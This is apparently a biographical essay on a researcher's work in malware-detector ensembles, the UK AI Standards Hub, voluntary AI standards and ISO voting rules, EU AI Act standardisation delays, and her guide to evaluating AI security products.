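While at Airbus, Rhode also studied how to combine detectors. To find good settings for her recurrent networks, she had trained many versions and kept only the best. In *Waste not*, Marques, Rhode and Gashi (2021) returned to 37 of these networks and tested whether the rejected ones were still useful in groups. They used the networks' existing predictions for 1,925 malicious and 2,141 benign programs, so they didn't have to train new ones.

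They tried groups of up to ten networks with different voting rules. If one vote was enough to label a program malicious, the average share of malware detected rose from 55% for a single network to 83% for a group of ten, but more benign programs were misclassified. If all ten had to agree, the average share of benign programs correctly cleared rose from 82% to 96%, but more malware was missed. A unanimous vote would suit process killing better because it makes killing a benign program less likely.

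These averages make the benefit look larger than it would be for someone who already had a good network. The best single network detected 90% of malware, and the best group of ten detected 94%. There are about 348 million ways to choose ten networks from 37, so the best group's result may be partly due to luck. Marques and colleagues found that the networks differed most usefully when they were trained with different algorithms or monitored programs for different lengths of time.

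Rhode also co-wrote *Adversarial Attacks on Machine Learning Cybersecurity Defences in Industrial Control Systems* (2020) with Eirini Anthi, Burnap, Wedgbury and others. They argue that machine-learning detectors protecting industrial equipment need extensive testing against deliberate attempts to mislead them.

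## Her work at BSI and her case for voluntary AI standards

Rhode's research had shown how much a detector's score depends on who tests it and how. Standards are one way for organisations to agree on how to run such tests, and at BSI she argued for them publicly. In October 2023 she presented the AI Standards Hub at the UN's Internet Governance Forum. Her essay on AI regulation for the Foundation for Science and Technology appeared in February 2024.

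In May 2024 she opened an online seminar for small and medium-sized firms on AI assurance, which means gathering evidence that an AI system works as promised. She had five minutes to introduce BSI's role, the benefits to small firms, and BridgeAI, the support programme behind the event, according to the schedule in BSI's *AI assurance*. Specialists, including the chair of an information security committee and a speaker from Microsoft, then covered the standards.

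These appearances don't show which standards she influenced, if any. As she told the IGF audience, volunteers on the expert committees write the text, so her name would probably not appear on a standard even if she had done a lot to get it started.

### The AI Standards Hub

The Hub began as a partnership of three organisations, with support from the UK government. The Alan Turing Institute, the national institute for data science and AI, contributed academic research. The National Physical Laboratory (NPL) contributed expertise in measurement, and BSI contributed its link to ISO. Rhode explained that the Hub needed this mixture because many requirements for responsible AI, such as tracing the data behind a model or making sure its results are reliable, are still open research problems.

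Part of the Hub's job is to help people navigate the standards relevant to AI. By October 2023 its database listed more than 300 that were published or planned. Rhode quizzed her audience on the jargon, including "JTC1" (the joint technical committee above the international AI committee) and "ART1" (BSI's own AI committee). She also asked whether anyone in the room helped to develop standards, and apparently nobody did.

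The Hub also offers training, holds events and does research to bring more kinds of people into standards work. Before the launch, its founders asked companies, regulators, academics and civil society groups what kept them from taking part. People said information was hard to find and they lacked the skills to contribute. They also struggled to persuade their employers that the work was worth the time, and wanted someone to identify which standards mattered most.

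In a survey for Oxford Information Labs' *AI Standards Hub Pilot Evaluation Report* (2023), nearly 70% of respondents agreed that the Hub was already helping the UK's AI community influence and engage with standards. The result is encouraging, but the survey measured opinion and not how many newcomers later joined a committee.

The leadership of the AI Standards Hub changed in 2026, with NPL and BSI taking over as the Turing Institute steps back to focus on a new mission, AI for national resilience. UKAS, the national accreditation body, joined the partnership in March. In November the Hub's website was closed for the transition, with a notice that it would reopen soon.

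### Why follow a voluntary code?

Rhode begins her essay by pointing out that AI covers several technologies, with uses that range from self-driving cars to choosing posts for a social media feed, and that the AI may be only one component of a larger system. Her argument depends on the premise that legislators cannot write technical rules for all of this, though she doesn't say so outright.

Governments have tended to set broad principles instead, and someone has to work out what a principle such as fairness requires of a programmer. Rhode would give this task to standards committees, which already bring together people who understand how to build and deploy the technology. She points out that governments were already relying on their standards. British guidance listed 17 international standards, along with government guidelines, to help regulators apply the government's five AI principles.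 A Brazilian bill from 2020 also used international standards to connect principles with technical measures.

Rhode's next point is that AI crosses borders. In one of her examples, a laboratory in China might build a model with American hardware and data labelled by people all over the world. In another, a question typed into a free language model might go to a data centre in Arizona and then to research teams in France within seconds. No single country's law covers the whole chain, but every company in it can follow the same international standard.

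A later case supports her. In December 2025 ETSI, a European standards body for telecommunications, released a standard on basic cyber security for AI. According to techUK's *ETSI sets out new European standard to strengthen AI cyber security* (2026), the standard builds partly on a British government code of practice, and the UK now plans to update its code to match. British guidance therefore helped shape a European standard even though the UK is outside the EU.

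In her IGF talk, Rhode explained more fully why a company would follow a code that it is free to ignore. Large AI developers were already writing their own codes of practice, she said, but each was slightly different. With a shared standard, a company could assure customers and suppliers of its quality and safety in terms they recognised. It could also make its products work with other companies' products and meet the trade requirements of new markets. Following a standard can also prepare an industry for regulation, which she said had happened with medical devices.

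Most of these rewards depend on somebody checking whether a developer follows the standard. A hospital that buys diagnostic software may insist on seeing a certificate, but a person who downloads a free chatbot probably won't. A developer that skips the standard may also release its product first.

At the end of her essay, Rhode calls for safety tools "as easy to deploy as the technologies themselves", and for relief from the market pressure on developers to release products as soon as they work. Such tools would make a standard easier to follow. Relieving the pressure is harder, and she doesn't explain who would do it. A voluntary standard can't do it alone, because competitors can ignore it. It would probably take a law, or large buyers who refused products that didn't meet the standard.

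### Consensus and who takes part

Rhode told the IGF that committees develop standards by "two-thirds consensus", but ISO distinguishes consensus from a two-thirds majority. Its rulebook, the ISO/IEC Directives, defines consensus as general agreement without sustained opposition on substantial issues from any important part of the interests concerned. Consensus doesn't have to be unanimous, but a two-thirds majority doesn't guarantee it, since the remaining third may include an important group that still objects. A committee may go through several drafts before it reaches consensus.

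The two-thirds figure comes from the formal votes that follow. A draft passes if two-thirds of the committee's participating members vote for it and no more than a quarter of all votes cast are against. Countries that did not help write the standard can also vote.

The limit on negative votes can be the harder condition to meet. If a committee has 30 participating members, and 20 vote for a draft and 10 against, the draft has its two-thirds majority but fails because a third of the votes are negative. If no other country votes, the draft needs 23 of the 30 votes. With only 20 members in favour, it could still pass if at least ten other countries voted and all of them supported it, because no more than a quarter of the votes would then be negative. Rhode was simplifying in a short talk, but her phrase makes a standard sound easier to pass than it is.

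Each country has one vote, so it matters who sits on the national committee that decides how to use it. In her essay, Rhode cites BSI's consumer network, whose members have seats on its committees, as evidence that public concerns are already part of the process. But Florian Ostmann, head of AI governance and regulatory innovation at the Alan Turing Institute, spoke straight after her at the IGF and said that although the process is open to everyone, civil society has been less strongly represented than industry, and small firms and start-ups less strongly than large companies.

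Nikita Bhangu, who led the UK government's policy on digital standards, gave a reason in the same session. Bhangu said that small firms, civil society and governments often lack the resources and specialist knowledge to take part (Alania, 2023, *Unlocking the potential of AI standards through multi-stakeholder collaboration*). Rhode's description of committee members as volunteers suggests a similar barrier, because a large company can more easily spare an employee for unpaid work.

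Rhode and Ostmann could both be right, since consumers can take part in standards work and still be heavily outnumbered. ANEC, which represents European consumer groups in that work, contributed from the beginning to the first standard written for the EU's AI Act, according to CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act*. It is harder to tell how much of what ANEC asked for ended up in the text.

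The balance of the European committee is still in dispute. In January 2025 campaigners investigating it met the European Commission to ask about its transparency rules and the range of experts on it, according to a European Ombudsman case document. In November 2026 the Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, asked the Commission to make the development of AI standards more transparent, as her office announced in *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026).

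### The standards she expected, and the EU's delays

Rhode told the IGF to expect ISO/IEC 42001 in December 2023 or January 2024. She was right about the timing, as iTeh Standards' *prEN 18286* cites the standard as ISO/IEC 42001:2023. It covers AI management systems, the policies and procedures through which an organisation controls how it develops and uses AI. Rhode called it the first international standard on AI, but it was only the first for AI management systems. ISO had already published other AI standards, including one on terminology in 2022.

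Rhode hoped to see ISO/IEC 42006 in the spring or summer of 2024, but ISO (2025) published it in July 2025, about a year later. She described it as a standard on audit practices for AI. More exactly, it sets requirements for the organisations that audit and certify AI management systems against 42001. A certificate therefore provides some evidence about how a company manages its AI, but much less about whether a particular product is safe.

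She also thought 42006 would be "very interesting" for compliance with the EU's AI Act. So far it has no formal role under the Act. A company is presumed to comply (the "presumption of conformity") only if it follows a harmonised standard, one that the EU has listed in its Official Journal for this purpose, and neither 42001 nor 42006 is on the list.

In May 2023, the European Commission instead asked two European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, to write standards for high-risk AI systems by April 2025. They missed that deadline and then an extended one in August 2025, according to the European Parliament's briefing *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026).

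In October 2025 CEN and CENELEC agreed on emergency measures, according to their *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025). They asked for a small group of experts already active on the committee to finish six of the most delayed drafts, so that the standards would be available by the end of 2026. This was probably quicker than recruiting new people, but it did nothing for the under-represented groups Ostmann had described.

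The first standard, EN 18286, came out in July 2026. It tells providers of AI systems how to set up and maintain a quality management system (CEN-CENELEC, *EN 18286 in the Spotlight*, 2026). It took effect as a harmonised standard on 14 October (Digital Policy Alert, *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*). A week later, the other standards were still in development, and the Commission had not requested any for general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots. Developers of these models can follow a code of practice instead, but this does not give them a presumption of conformity.

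In May 2026 the EU amended its AI Act and postponed the rules for high-risk AI, partly because the standards were not ready. Most of these rules now apply from December 2027, but those for AI built into products the EU already regulates apply from August 2028. Rhode had presented standards as a way to put AI law into practice. She had noted in her essay that the European standards were unfinished, but she did not discuss what would happen if they were late.

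EN 18286 illustrates her argument about borders. BSI published it in the UK on 23 July 2026, so a British company that sells high-risk AI in the EU can work from the same document as its European competitors. BSI's *Framework that sets out route for compliance with EU AI Act launches* (2026) promised a presumption of conformity, although this took effect only in October. The draft included an annex matching its requirements to those of 42001, which should save some work for companies that had adopted the international standard. Those companies still have a second standard to follow, though, and Rhode had hoped that one would be enough for everybody.

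### *AI for Security*

The standards may also be late because some of the underlying science is unfinished. In *AI for Security*, her 2023 guide for CyBOK, Rhode warned that forthcoming laws would require AI systems to be robust and explainable, but that the methods for complying came from "immature research fields". Committees can't standardise a test that researchers have yet to work out. This may be one reason 42001 and EN 18286 deal with how a company is run and not with how well its AI performs.

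The guide is for people who build or buy AI products for cyber security, and much of it reads like advice drawn from her doctorate. She warns against judging a model by one number, since a score of 95% in a mathematics exam doesn't show how hard the exam was or whether the person is better at algebra than geometry. Drawing on a study by Arp and colleagues, she lists three common mistakes in research: using unrepresentative samples, letting information from the test data leak into training, and testing only on data from one source and period. She also advises against the k-fold method, which she had used in her own malware papers, because it can cause such leaks, for example by training a malware model on newer files than the ones it is tested on.

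For buyers, she suggests tests that work even if the seller won't reveal how the product works:

- Try it on recent attacks collected from your own network, since the product may simply recognise well-known ones.
- Stop a copy from updating and see how quickly its performance declines on new data.
- Alter some malware that the product already detects, and check whether it still does.
- Feed it meaningless data to see how it reacts to something entirely new.

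She admits that these tests won't always be practical. In that case the buyer should at least ask for the false positive and false negative rates, and for details of the data behind them.

Rhode was cautious about automatic responses to attacks, the subject of her process-killing research. Commercial products generally used machine learning to detect attacks but followed human-written rules to respond, because an unexpected response could interrupt a business. She concluded that fully autonomous responses were "still considered too risky", though she thought this might soon change.

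### How fast is AI changing cyber security?

Rhode later joined CyBOK's Executive Board, where her task was to encourage companies to use the reference work. In her September 2024 interview with CyBOK, she suggested that it could improve recruitment. Employers often use professional certificates to shortlist applicants, but these are not necessarily a good sign of experience. She and colleagues in industry had been discussing whether CyBOK could help recruiters design short tests instead.

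She also said in the interview that ChatGPT had not had "quite the earth-shattering impact on cyber security that many thought it would", meaning that it had not made existing products and practices obsolete. She argued that old patterns keep coming back in cyber security and that marketing makes change look faster than it is. A year earlier, she had opened her slides on the guide with slogans such as "Machine learning infused security software". Society takes time to absorb a new technology, so she thought the people who write standards and guidance had time to be thoughtful. The EU's experience suggests that they have less time than she thought.

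Her view of ChatGPT was reasonable in 2024, but AI's ability to attack software has since improved quickly. In April 2026 the AI company Anthropic limited access to a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, because of its hacking ability, allowing only selected organisations to use it to help secure their software.

Rhode's point about old patterns has held up better. In *Securing the age of AI*, an interview with a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, Powell writes that AI often speeds up familiar attacks and worsens long-standing weaknesses. Defenders may therefore recognise most of what they face. But if attackers can exploit known flaws sooner, companies that take weeks to fix them will still have to change their practices.
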